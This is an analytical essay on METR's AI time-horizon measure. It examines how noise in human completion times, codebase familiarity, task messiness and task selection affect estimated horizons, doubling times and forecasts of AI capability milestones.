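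An outsider who lacks such knowledge may finish on time but deliver the wrong thing, and the completion time wouldn't show this disadvantage. Issue 8 is a small example, since its ratio is the lowest of the four but the contractor's solution was the only one the maintainers couldn't accept. For long projects, comparing times alone could make outsiders look nearly as good as insiders even when an employer would much prefer the insider's work.

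### Is AI an outsider or an insider?

METR compares AI systems with outside contractors because the systems start a task knowing no more about it than the contractors do. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* argues that most software development depends heavily on context, and that METR should have concluded from its internal experiment that it was measuring the wrong thing. This is a strong objection to using the horizon to count the hours of labour AI could replace. It is much weaker if the aim is to measure what AI can do with given information, because it would be unfair to compare a system that has only the issue's text with a person who has worked on the code for two years.

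Comparing an AI system with human completion times gets harder when the system can read a repository in minutes, because it doesn't have the human outsider's main handicap, slow reading. If a contractor spends 76 minutes of an 81-minute repair finding the right file, an evaluator may set the task's length at 81 minutes. But if the system finds the file almost at once, that length is a poor measure of how hard the remaining work is for the system. Reading the repository gives the system the part of an insider's knowledge that is in the files.

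Albanie argues that much of the rest is attainable too. AI models can take in information far faster than people, but developers don't usually give them what employees learn from, such as chat threads, emails, plans and records of meetings. Albanie calls this unused information a "context overhang". Much of it is in formats meant for people, and sharing it creates security risks, but Albanie expects companies to overcome both problems because the information is valuable. Agents would then gain most of the benefit people get from onboarding, or more, and their horizons on work that requires context would rise sharply.

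This argument holds only if AI models can use such information well once they have it, and recent evidence on that is mixed. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on regular work at the research organisation Epoch AI, including tasks that required them to gather context. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on picking up patterns from examples. Given many examples of Epoch's graphic style, Fable 5.1 still produced a cluttered chart, while one of Epoch's designers produced a clean, simple one.

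Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested newer versions of both models and four other models on real Epoch tasks, and none met the organisation's standard for employees. These tests cover one organisation and measure quality instead of time, and most of the work isn't software maintenance. Still, they suggest that access to an organisation's internal documents doesn't yet give a model the judgement of someone who works there.

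An employer can choose the comparison more simply by asking whether it has already paid for an engineer to learn the code. Suppose a new engineer spends a month, or 167 hours, learning the code and then stays for three years of 2,000 hours each. Spread over those years, the learning adds less than 3% to the cost of each hour, so a five-minute repair costs little more than five minutes of pay. If the employer has no such engineer and needs only one repair, it has to pay for a contractor's 81 minutes.

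Developers who know the code best seem to gain least from AI help. METR's 2025 trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, found moderate evidence that AI tools slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they had done most often.

AI may also be helping people become insiders faster. DX's *AI cuts developer onboarding time in half* reports that at six multinational companies, new engineers who used AI every day submitted their tenth pull request after 49 days, compared with 91 days for those who didn't use it. The data can't fully support the title's claim, because engineers who use AI daily may differ from the others in many ways, and AI could help them submit ten pull requests sooner without helping them understand the code. A better test would be to take the AI away after a few months and time both groups on the same repairs.

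## Whether tasks that take people longer are harder for AI

AI systems fail more often on METR's software tasks that take people longer, so human time is useful for measuring AI systems' abilities. But human time poorly predicts which tasks of similar length a system will fail, and in some other kinds of work it poorly predicts failure even across tasks of different lengths.

### Why longer tasks might be harder

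A long task usually has more steps than a short one, and an AI system may have to get nearly all of them right. If a system completes each step correctly 99% of the time and can't repair its mistakes, it will finish a ten-step task about 90% of the time but a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) suggests this as a possible reason that human completion time predicts difficulty for AI well in some kinds of work.

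The explanation fails when extra length doesn't mean extra steps. Questions about an hour-long video may take no more reasoning than questions about a short one. METR reports that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a small drop for such a large difference in length. (People can skip through a video, so its length is also a poor estimate of how long they would need.)

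Some changes make a task slower for people and easier for AI. Kwa and colleagues modified a task that involves finding a fact in a collection of documents by giving the files and folders meaningless names and removing the name of the relevant report from the instructions. The human time rose from 24 minutes to 53. Based on the average relationship between human time and AI success on METR's tasks, o1's success rate should have dropped from 34% to about 21%, but it rose to 50%. The original instructions mentioned "the AR report", and o1 often searched for those words, found nothing because the file used the name "ARA report", and guessed. Without the misleading clue, it searched more widely. This is only one task, and some of the improvement may be luck.

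### A close fit over a very wide range

Kwa and colleagues averaged the success rates of all their models on each task and compared these averages with the logarithm of human time. They report an R² of 0.83 in one place and about 0.80 in another, which means that a line fitted to the logarithm of human time accounts for about four-fifths of the variation in average success.

This is a close fit, but METR's tasks range from a few seconds to many hours, a factor of more than 10,000. A wide range makes prediction look better. Age is an excellent guide to height among children from one to 16, for example, but a poor one among children in the same school class. For a straight-line relationship,

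R² = b²V ÷ (b²V + s²)

Here b is the slope of the line, V is the variance of the logarithm of task length, and s² is the variance in success that length doesn't explain. If an evaluator looks only at tasks of similar length, V shrinks while b and s² stay the same. Suppose that tasks are spread evenly over a 10,000-fold range and R² is 0.83. The same relationship would give much lower values over narrower ranges:

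| Longest task compared with shortest | R² |
|---|---|
| 10,000 times as long | 0.83 |
| 100 times as long | 0.55 |
| 10 times as long | 0.23 |
| Twice as long | 0.03 |

In METR's 2025 results for GPT-5 on tasks near its horizon, which covered only a twofold range of lengths, the model always solved a third of the tasks, always failed a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved each mixed task half the time, two-thirds of the variation in its results came from which task it was attempting. Human completion time could explain very little of this variation, because the tasks all took people similar amounts of time.

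Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. If a system's chance of success depended only on a task's length, about 60% of its sets of repeated attempts at a task would have been all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%. An AI system with a two-hour horizon will therefore reliably do some two-hour jobs and reliably fail others, rather than have a 50% chance on each. A manager would learn more by trying the system on a few typical jobs than by estimating how long they take.

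Success rates can also change abruptly between neighbouring task lengths. *How to game the METR plot* (2025), a post on LessWrong, points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an estimated horizon of 59 minutes but solved almost 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours. It solved none of those that take two to four hours, which pulled the estimate down. METR's suite then had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, so a few unusual tasks could have caused the sudden drop.

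Models also sometimes fail tasks that are very easy for people, and these failures can distort their time horizons. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. The failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it fell to 50% at a longer task length. The post concludes that human time is "a very imperfect proxy for difficulty-for-models".

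Overall, tasks that take people longer are still harder for AI, and this relationship doesn't come mostly from the SWAA tasks, which take seconds and which nearly every recent model solves. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) refitted METR's data without the shortest tasks, and the slope barely changed. The check was needed because success rates differ enough between task collections to produce a correlation by themselves. GPT-4o, for example, solved 98% of SWAA, 30% of HCAST and none of RE-Bench.

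### Learning difficulty from AI results

METR's formula treats all one-hour tasks as equally hard. Item response theory, which exam designers use, instead works out each task's difficulty from the results. If nine out of ten AI systems solve one task and only two solve another, the second is harder, even if both take people an hour.

A common version of the theory uses the formula

p = σ(a(θ − b))

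where p is the probability of success, θ is the system's ability and b is the task's difficulty. The third quantity, a, is the task's discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong systems from weak ones. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, gives the example of an exam that asks for 3 × 2. Almost every student gets it right, so it hardly separates them, while a simple proof separates strong students from weak ones much better. A computer finds the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best explain all the results together.

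METR's formula has nearly the same shape. It replaces b with the logarithm of human time and θ with the logarithm of the horizon, and it assigns a slope to each AI system rather than to each task. Kwa and colleagues like this version because they can calculate one system's horizon without using the others' results, and because the horizon is expressed as a time. Difficulties in item response theory have no natural unit, so a difficulty of 1.3 has meaning only relative to other tasks. The disadvantage of METR's version is that it ignores everything that makes a task hard except how long it takes people.

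There is good evidence that AI systems share difficulties that human completion times don't capture. Kwa and colleagues compared the success rates of pairs of models across tasks and found an average correlation of about 0.7. When they compared how much better or worse each model did than its time horizon and the task's length would predict, the correlation was still 0.38. If one model does worse than predicted on a task, others probably will too.

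Moss used item response theory to estimate how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty for AI in METR's data. A task that is one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is as hard for AI as a typical task 4.7 times as long. About two-thirds of one-hour tasks would therefore be as hard as typical tasks of between 13 minutes and 4.7 hours, and the rest would fall outside that range. Some of this spread comes from errors in the human times.

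Differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length have little effect on a 50% horizon, because unusually easy and hard tasks roughly cancel out, but they matter when someone needs reliable results. Moss estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an 80% chance of completing a 21-minute task of average difficulty for its length. For a task drawn at random from all those of the same length, the model has an 80% chance only if the length is less than a minute. METR put the model's 80% horizon at 15 minutes. Employers can't restrict their work to tasks of average difficulty, so Moss's lower figure would be the relevant one if it were right. But a statistician who works with METR replied that a similar analysis gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. The statistician thinks Moss found a larger spread in difficulty by including tasks that nobody had timed.

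In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) used the theory in reverse, to predict human times from AI results. On METR's tasks, the difficulties they estimated from AI results matched the logarithm of human time well (R² = 0.81). On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the R² was only 0.45, though 92% of their predictions were between half and twice the actual human time. They left out challenges that no model had solved.

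If the method worked everywhere, evaluators could stop paying people to do tasks, but it assumes that tasks which are harder for AI also take people longer, so it can't be used to check that assumption. It would predict a shorter human time for the documents with meaningless file names than for the originals, because they were easier for o1, but people took more than twice as long.

### Nearly flat from two minutes to 30

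Nguyen and Fithian combined the two approaches. They learned the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks from AI results and used human time to help explain it:

difficulty = f(log t) + family effect + remainder

The family effect covers what similar tasks have in common, and the remainder covers what is specific to one task. The function f converts human time into AI difficulty. In METR's formula, f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a smooth curve built from joined pieces, and required only that it never decrease as human time increases. They used the same curve for all 26 AI systems.

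To check whether the extra flexibility was worthwhile, they divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitting each model to four groups at a time and predicting the results on the fifth. The full model and a simpler one that also used a spline both predicted better than a straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from systems of roughly the GPT-4 era, with horizons between two and 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the straight line and the spline give almost the same results, so the correction barely changes the latest horizons.

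Nguyen and Fithian drew two diagnostic plots to show how the flat stretch between two and 30 minutes affects the construct validity of the horizon. The first plots each task's AI difficulty against its human completion time. A reference line shows how steep the curve would have to be for human time to explain as much of the variation in difficulty as all other factors combined. Over the whole range, the curve is steep enough for human time to be a good predictor of difficulty. Between two and 30 minutes, it is much too shallow, so an AI system is hardly more likely to fail a 20-minute task than a five-minute one.

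The second plot shows the chance that each system would succeed on tasks of seven lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, with the systems in order of release date. Most of the curves are well apart, but those for four-minute and 15-minute tasks are close together. A system's horizon can therefore rise from four minutes to 15 with very little improvement. For example, an older system might solve 50% of four-minute tasks and 46% of 15-minute tasks. If a new version solved 50% of the 15-minute tasks, its horizon would be almost four times as long, but it would complete only four more of every hundred 15-minute tasks.

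Lewis (2026) makes a broader version of this complaint in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, arguing that no measure of AI capability has steps of equal size the way the Celsius scale does. Nguyen and Fithian's correction is narrower, because they find that human time is a fairly consistent measure outside the flat stretch.

They also warn that another flat or unusually steep stretch could appear among tasks longer than METR's current maximum of about 30 hours. An evaluator who fitted only a straight line would miss it. If week-long tasks were barely harder for AI than day-long ones, a small improvement could take a system's horizon from a day to a week, and people would probably mistake it for a dramatic advance.

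### Messier tasks

One thing that makes some tasks harder than others of the same length is what Kwa and colleagues call messiness. They rated HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 factors, with one point for each that applied. A task gets a point if, for example:

- it provides no way to check an answer
- the environment changes while the person or AI system is working
- it requires careful use of something that can run out, such as a limited number of guesses
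- several things need coordinating in real time

The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues think writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

On HCAST, each extra messiness point lowered the models' success rate by about eight percentage points compared with what the task's length would predict. For tasks that take people an hour, a model's success rate would be about 32 percentage points lower on one that scores six for messiness than on one that scores two. Messiness explained roughly a quarter of the variation that length did not. The linear estimate doesn't work for the messiest tasks, because a task with 14 points would have a success rate 87 percentage points lower than an average task of the same length, which would usually put it below zero.

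Longer tasks also tended to be messier, so messiness may explain some of the apparent effect of length. If METR added many long but tidy tasks, AI horizons might rise without any change in the systems.

Messiness lowered success rates but didn't seem to slow progress. On tasks shorter than an hour, models' success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 for both messier and cleaner tasks. This supports using the horizon to track the rate of improvement, but employers with messy work can rely on the result less, because even METR's messier tasks are clean compared with many real projects.

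The eight-point estimate is probably too high, because Kwa and colleagues chose factors that they expected to trouble models and that should all make tasks harder. They describe the list as "at least somewhat adversarially selected against current models" and expect it to work less well for models released much earlier or later. For example, in 2025 they singled out tasks that involve guessing a hidden mathematical function through costly tests as among the hardest for their length. In METR's 2026 analysis, Claude Opus 4.5 never solved one such task, but its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, solved it in 83% of attempts.

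### Other kinds of work

Mertens and colleagues found that the time a task takes people has much less effect on whether AI succeeds in a broad survey of office and professional work. Experienced workers rated AI answers to more than 12,000 examples of text-based tasks from across the US economy and reported how long each task takes people. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits, and about 60% of answers met that standard.

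In this survey, a tenfold increase in human time lowered the success rate by less than seven percentage points. With the slope that Mertens and colleagues found in METR's data, the same increase would lower a 60% success rate to about 34%. Computer and mathematical jobs had almost the same shallow slope as the rest of the survey, so the gap between the two results isn't simply due to differences between software and other work.

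A shallow slope also makes a time horizon almost meaningless, because a small change in success rate changes it a lot. Suppose a better model raises the success rate on tasks of a given length from 60% to 66%. The tasks it can complete 60% of the time become 1.7 times as long with METR's slope, and nine times as long with the survey's. This is why Mertens and colleagues calculate that the time horizon doubles every 2.7 months in their data, while success rates rise by only eight to ten percentage points a year. They prefer to report the success rates.

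The survey isn't a close substitute for METR's timed tasks. Errors in the reported times would flatten the slope, though Mertens and colleagues calculate that people's estimates would have to be off by a typical factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. A more serious concern is that every prompt contained all the necessary information and asked for no more than 700 words. If a report takes an employee a day because the figures are scattered across the company, supplying the figures removes most of the work, but the recorded time is still a day. AI would then seem to do well on a day-long task after doing only a small part of it.

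A finding from freelance programming is harder to dismiss on those grounds. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark contains about 1,400 jobs from the freelance website Upwork, for which clients paid over $1 million in total. In its comparison of domains, METR found no significant correlation between a job's price range and the success rate of OpenAI's o1. In his January 2026 post, Kwa describes this more broadly as a lack of correlation between a task's price and a model's success, and calls price "a decent proxy for engineer-hours". He says he still doesn't know why the correlation is missing.

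If price is a good proxy for hours, this is evidence from paid work against the premise that longer tasks are harder for AI. But price may be a poor proxy. A $1,000 job might take ten hours at $100 an hour or 40 hours at $25. Clients often have to set a price before anyone knows the cause of a bug, and they may offer more because the repair is urgent or because nobody has accepted the job. A price also covers the risk that the work will take longer than expected. These factors would weaken the link between price and hours, and so between price and AI success, even if AI did fail more often on longer jobs.

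The result also concerns one model from 2024, and the lack of a significant correlation doesn't rule out a weak one. METR advises against calculating a "task value horizon" from SWE-Lancer and suggests reporting the share of the money a model would have earned, which is closer to what an employer wants to know. To find out whether hours predict success on these jobs, someone would have to pay freelancers to do a sample of them and record how long each one takes.

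## How errors in human times change AI estimates and forecasts

METR's task lengths contain errors, and how these affect AI estimates depends on their pattern. Random errors partly cancel out across a large suite. If all the task lengths are off by the same factor, every horizon shifts but the doubling time doesn't change. An error that varies with task length distorts both.

### How noisy the times are

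In a March 2026 note, METR estimated the size of the random errors by comparing the times of people who had completed the same task. It estimated that about 80% of individual completion times fall within a factor of three of the task's true length, which is the average METR would get if it timed a great many of its baseliners. If that average is four hours, about one baseliner in ten would finish in less than 80 minutes, and about one in ten would need more than 12 hours.

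Researchers' estimates are less accurate. METR had estimates for some tasks and later timed people on them. Comparing the two suggests that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, so a four-hour task would usually get an estimate of between one and 16 hours.

METR assumes that both kinds of error are log-normal. The natural logarithm of one person's time has a standard deviation of 0.78 around the true value, and the logarithm of an estimate has one of 1.05. Averaging the times of n people divides the 0.78 by √n, which gives these ranges:

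| Where the task length comes from | 80% of lengths are within this factor of the true one |
|---|---|
| A researcher's estimate | 3.8 |
| One successful attempt | 2.7 |
| Two successful attempts | 2.0 |
| Four successful attempts | 1.6 |

METR's baseliners seem to vary more than the 494 developers in Jørgensen's data, whose corresponding standard deviation is about 0.59. One possible reason is that METR's tasks cover several fields, so the baseliners' familiarity with them varies more.

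The estimates may be even less accurate than the table suggests. In a comment on Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistician who works with METR recalled hearing that, for some tasks, only 60% of estimates were within a factor of three of the average human time. METR's March figures imply about 70%. Korenblit, a data science student who reanalysed METR's raw timings, found that using the larger error changed the results little. Korenblit also found that extreme times, especially very slow ones, are more common than in a log-normal distribution, so an unlucky choice of baseliner can make a task's length wrong by much more than a factor of three.

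When times vary this much, the choice of average matters too. Thomas Kwa wrote in a January post for METR that ordinary (arithmetic) averages would be about 25% higher than METR's geometric means. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it predicts AI success better, but an employer's wage bill depends on the arithmetic mean. Suppose a company gives 100 similar jobs to different contractors, and 50 jobs take one hour each and the other 50 take nine. The company pays for 500 hours, or five hours per job, but the geometric mean is three hours.

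### Why the longest tasks are probably overrated

Random errors do not cancel out among the longest tasks. In a hypothetical suite, 40 tasks take seven hours and ten take 28 hours. Researchers' estimates of these times are four times too high for one task in ten, four times too low for another one in ten, and correct for the rest.

The suite then has 12 tasks recorded as taking 28 hours, but four of them actually take seven, while only one of the 33 tasks recorded as taking seven hours actually takes 28. Because there are more medium tasks than long ones, more tasks are wrongly put in the long group than wrongly left out of it. The task with the longest recorded length, 112 hours, also actually takes 28.

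For this reason, METR thinks its time estimates for most of its longest tasks are probably too high. An AI system that completes one of the seven-hour tasks wrongly estimated at 28 hours would get credit for 28 hours of work.

METR's rule of dropping failed attempts has the opposite effect on long tasks that people attempted under timed conditions. Nobody has measured the two effects together, so it is unclear which is larger.

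Noise in the human times also makes the fitted success curve too shallow. Some tasks recorded as short are really long, and some recorded as long are really short, so AI systems fail more of the "short" tasks and pass more of the "long" ones than they would if the times were accurate. For a system in the middle of the range, the task length at which the curve crosses 50% barely changes. But the strongest systems pass most of the suite, and METR has few long tasks to show where their success falls to 50%, so a curve that is too shallow puts that point at too long a task length.

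With METR's formula, a system that completes 80% of two-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of

h = 2 hours × 4^(1/β)

The same success rate on two-hour tasks gives a horizon of eight hours if the curve's slope, β, is 1, and 14.5 hours if noise flattens the curve and lowers β to 0.7.

The 80% horizon comes out too short, because a shallow success curve falls to 80% too soon. METR suggests that 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, but finds it hard to rule out anything from no change to a 50% increase.

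### Estimating a horizon without the noise

METR can't remove the errors from its task lengths, but it can add more errors and see what happens. This is the idea behind SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". METR applied it as follows:

1. Multiply each task length by a random factor, using larger factors for estimated lengths than for timed ones and leaving the SWAA tasks alone.
2. Calculate the AI systems' horizons again, and repeat this with 200 sets of random factors at each of several noise levels.
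3. Fit a curve that relates the horizon to the amount of added noise, then follow the curve back to the point where there would be no noise at all.

The curve has the form

horizon with added noise ÷ recorded horizon = e^(cλ)

Here λ is the variance of the added noise as a multiple of the noise variance already in the data, and c measures how strongly the horizon responds to added noise. The recorded data have λ = 0, and λ = 1 doubles the noise variance. Setting λ = −1 would remove the noise, so the corrected horizon is the recorded one multiplied by e^(−c).

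For Claude Opus 4.6, this reduces the 50% horizon by 36%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 38 minutes. c is about 0.45, which means that doubling the noise lengthened the horizon by about 57% on the fitted curve.

The result is very uncertain. When METR doubled the noise, 95% of the simulated horizons for this model fell between no increase and an increase of 150%. If the errors already in the data had an effect in that range, the corrected horizon could be from a little under five hours to 12 hours. The method also assumes that removing noise reverses the effect of adding it, which METR can't test without better human times.

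METR repeated the correction with three other success curves, and the corrected horizons all fell between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. Without the correction, the four curves give horizons from about 8 hours 20 minutes to 12 hours. The narrower range suggests that noise caused much of the difference between the curves. It doesn't show whether METR's figures for the noise are right, since all four corrections use the same ones.

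The choice of tasks matters about as much. With only the private tasks, whose instructions METR has not published, the model's horizon is 7 hours 11 minutes before the correction and 5 hours 20 minutes after it. METR considers the limited selection of tasks the biggest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

As a simpler check, METR reduced every task length above eight hours to eight. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by only 10% to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours because the fitted curve extends beyond the longest task. A few greatly overestimated tasks therefore can't be the main reason for the long horizons. The check would not detect smaller overestimates, such as a two-hour task recorded as six hours.

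The SIMEX correction hardly changes the 50% horizon for models older than Claude Opus 4.5, so the noise in human times makes recent progress look faster than it was. A drop from 12 hours to 7 hours and 38 minutes is about two-thirds of a doubling, or about 85 days of progress at the 131-day doubling time METR found for models released since 2023.

METR's published confidence intervals don't include any of the noise in human completion times. When ErnestScribbler added it, the intervals grew by 14%, a small increase given how wide they already were.

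### When every time is off by the same factor

Suppose professionals are k times as fast as METR's baseliners on every task. A system with a ten-hour horizon in baseliners' time would then have a horizon of 10/k hours in professionals' time. To reach ten hours in professionals' time, AI systems would need a horizon of 10k hours on METR's scale. If D is the doubling time, this takes an additional

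delay = D × log₂(k)

The gap of five to 18 times between maintainers and contractors comes from short repairs, but it is useful for seeing how much a large error could matter:

| How much faster professionals are (k) | Extra doublings | Delay if the horizon doubles every 207 days | Delay if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 207 days | 3.6 months |
| 5 | 2.3 | About 480 days | About 8 months |
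| 10 | 3.3 | About 690 days | 12 months |
| 18 | 4.2 | About 860 days | 15 months |

If the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reports continues, the horizon will grow from about a working week to a month of work (167 hours) by around the middle of 2027. If the horizon is measured by the completion times of professionals instead of baseliners, it would reach a month in spring 2028 if professionals are five times as fast as baseliners, or in autumn 2028 if they are 18 times as fast.

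This is why METR cares more about the trend than about the level. Kwa and colleagues argue that even if their measurements were off by a factor of ten, the trend would still imply that within a decade AI agents will be able to do a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. Because growth is exponential, even a large measurement error delays the forecast only modestly, and the delay shrinks as progress speeds up. An 18-fold error adds more than two years at the 2025 paper's doubling time, but only 15 months at the latest one.

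An employer deciding what work to give AI today can't wait for the horizon to grow. A 40-hour horizon falls to eight hours when divided by five and to just over two hours when divided by 18.

The argument also depends on the trend continuing. If progress stopped when METR's horizon reached 300 hours, AI systems would have passed the one-month milestone in baseliners' time. But professionals who were five times as fast would need only 60 hours for the same tasks, so measured in their time, AI systems would never reach the milestone.

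In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, AI horizons change by a factor of 2.3 if all the human times are wrong in the same direction by about as much as one person typically differs from another. Random errors of that size would partly cancel out, because some tasks would seem too long and others too short. A factor of 2.3 moves the forecast date of a milestone by 1.2 doublings, or between four and five months at the latest doubling time.

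Counting failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%, which would bring a milestone forward by between one and two months at the latest growth rate. An employer comparing AI with its own fast engineers would also need a much larger correction for how quickly those engineers work, which would lower horizons.

### When the error changes with length

Professionals are unlikely to be faster than baseliners by the same factor on every task. Suppose instead that

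professional time = a × (baseliner time)^b

If b is 1, this reduces to the constant factor, with a = 1/k. If b is greater than 1, professional times rise more steeply than baseliner times, so a professional's advantage shrinks on longer tasks. If b is less than 1, the advantage grows.

When a baseliner's time doubles, the professional's time is multiplied by 2^b. So if AI horizons double every D days when measured in baseliners' time, they double every D/b days when measured in professionals' time. For example, METR's 131-day doubling time would become 109 days if b were 1.2, and 164 days if b were 0.8. The factor a changes the date of each milestone but not the doubling time.

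Knowledge of a codebase could make b greater than 1. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that an outsider spends 80 minutes learning the code and then works as fast as a maintainer. A job that takes the maintainer five minutes takes the outsider 85 minutes, and a job that takes the maintainer one month takes the outsider one month and 80 minutes. From the shorter job to the longer one, the outsider's time doubles about seven times and the maintainer's doubles 11 times. AI progress over this range would be about 1.6 times as fast when measured in maintainers' time as in outsiders' time.

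In this example, the maintainer-time horizon starts far behind METR's but has almost caught up by the time both reach one month. The 15-month delay for professionals who are 18 times as fast would then greatly overestimate the delay in reaching a one-month milestone. If outsiders stayed half as fast as maintainers on long projects, the remaining delay would be about one doubling time.

Teamwork could make b less than 1. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging but can divide up a month-long project. A colleague of Cotra's has therefore proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would take. Suppose a team needs one hour for a one-hour task but only 250 hours for a task that takes one person 1,000. Then b is 0.8, and a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months when measured in one person's time doubles every 4.5 months when measured in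 the team's.

Kwa thinks that errors of this kind would have little effect on METR's long-run trend, because the tasks cover a 10,000-fold range of lengths. For example, the human times might be correct for the shortest tasks, with an error that grows steadily to a factor of three for the longest. If the longest tasks really take three times as long as recorded, b is about 1.12 and the original doubling time of 207 days becomes 185 days. If they take a third as long, b is about 0.88 and the doubling time becomes 235 days.

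The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of ErnestScribbler's analysis. Changing the tasks had a larger effect. When METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1, the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the sets of models also differed slightly.

### METR's test on SWE-bench Verified

In one comparison, the gap between two sets of human times changed greatly with task length. SWE-bench Verified comes with annotators' estimates of how long each repair would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR paid contractors to do six of these repairs and compared their times with the estimates:

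| | Annotators' estimate | Contractors' time |
|---|---|---|
| Short repairs | 3.9 minutes | 32.9 minutes |
| Longer repairs | 120 minutes | 131.6 minutes |

The contractors took more than eight times as long as the estimates on the short repairs, but only 10% longer on the longer ones. Treating the annotators' figures as professional times gives

b = log(120 ÷ 3.9) ÷ log(131.6 ÷ 32.9) ≈ 2.5

Horizons should therefore double about 2.5 times as fast with the annotators' estimates as with contractors' times. On METR's main tasks, the doubling time for 2024 models was 143 days, so the formula predicts about 58 days for SWE-bench Verified. Kwa and colleagues found about 70 days. They suggest that the annotators underestimated how long contractors need for the easiest repairs, which would make weaker models' horizons too short and later progress look faster than it was.

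The agreement is encouraging, but it is based on only six repairs. b would be 1.8 if contractors had averaged 20 minutes on the short repairs instead of 32.9, and 3.2 if they had averaged 45 minutes.

The annotators also gave only rough figures, choosing from broad ranges such as one to four hours instead of estimating an exact time. The figures of 120 and 3.9 minutes appear to be midpoints of these ranges, since 120 is the geometric mean of 60 and 240 minutes, and 3.9 is that of one and 15 minutes. A repair that the annotators expected to take ten minutes would therefore count as 3.9 minutes.

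The formula can't hold for much longer tasks. With b at 2.5, a job that takes a contractor 16 hours would take an engineer who knows the code more than 250 hours. At best, the formula describes repairs that take contractors between half an hour and two hours.

The 70-day doubling time may also have other causes. SWE-bench Verified is a standard benchmark made from public code, so AI developers may have improved their models on this kind of repair faster than on software work in general. METR could find out how much of the difference comes from the human times by timing contractors on a larger sample of the repairs and recalculating the horizons.

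The annotators' estimates may not be errors. They were meant to describe engineers who know the code, and nobody has checked them against such engineers' actual times. If the estimates are accurate, AI progress was faster when measured in those engineers' time than in contractors' time, because the engineers' advantage over contractors shrinks on longer repairs. The estimates would then be wrong only as a record of contractors' times. Timing engineers who have had a few hours with the code would settle this.

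### Untimed tasks and recent acceleration

Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks with lengths of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. The original suite had 14 such tasks, and METR had timed people on six. Tom Cunningham has warned that, because of this, METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

The wide range of task lengths protects the trend since 2019, but it does much less for a trend over one year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, has a horizon of one hour on the newer suite, and Claude Opus 4.6, released about a year later, has one of 12. The effect of an error at the long end is easy to calculate:

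| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | Doubling time over the year |
|---|---|
| 12 hours, as recorded | 3.3 months |
| 7 hours 38 minutes, after the SIMEX correction | 4.1 months |
| 4 hours, if long tasks really take a third of their recorded length | 6 months |
| 36 hours, if they really take three times their recorded length | 2.3 months |

A threefold error in the long tasks could therefore create most of an apparent acceleration or hide an even larger one. Single estimates are often wrong by this much, but the errors would have to be in the same direction across many tasks to move the horizon this far. That could happen if the same few researchers made most of the estimates and shared a tendency to guess too high or too low.

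Cotra notes that METR's dataset had 19 software tasks that researchers estimated would take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least once, and four reliably. Even if several of the estimates are too high, the model could do many tasks that would take a person much of a day. But 19 tasks are too few to show whether its time horizon is eight hours or 16.

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues probably makes this problem worse, because it includes much longer tasks whose human completion times are estimated. If those estimates are too high, the horizon may still have grown quickly, but it would be shorter than a working week and its doubling time would be longer than 3.6 months.

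If METR gave harder tasks to stronger baseliners, which is ErnestScribbler's untested worry, the effect would be the opposite. In the earlier example of a weak and a strong baseliner, the recorded task lengths double three times where one person's times would double four times, so b is 4/3. A measured doubling time of 3.6 months would then be 2.7 months if task lengths were based on any one person's times.

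Adding more baselines wouldn't fix this error if METR kept assigning people to tasks in the same way. METR would need to compare people who had done both short and long tasks. The reanalysis found that the doubling time was stable under the errors it could test, but it couldn't test this one, which could still change the doubling time.

Errors in estimates for the newest models also affect forecasts by changing which growth curve seems most plausible. Moss fitted several curves to METR's data, and two of them fitted about equally well but gave different dates. The average date for a one-month horizon was September 2028 with steady exponential growth and November 2027 with an accelerating growth rate. For a horizon of 125 years, which some forecasters use as the threshold for AI able to automate coding, the average date was July 2032 with the steady exponential and December 2029 with the accelerating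 curve.

Moss treated the human times as exact and warns that this makes the forecast ranges too narrow. Korenblit allowed for errors in the times in a similar model and found that a trend with a bend in early 2024 fitted slightly better than a straight one, but did not consider the result conclusive.

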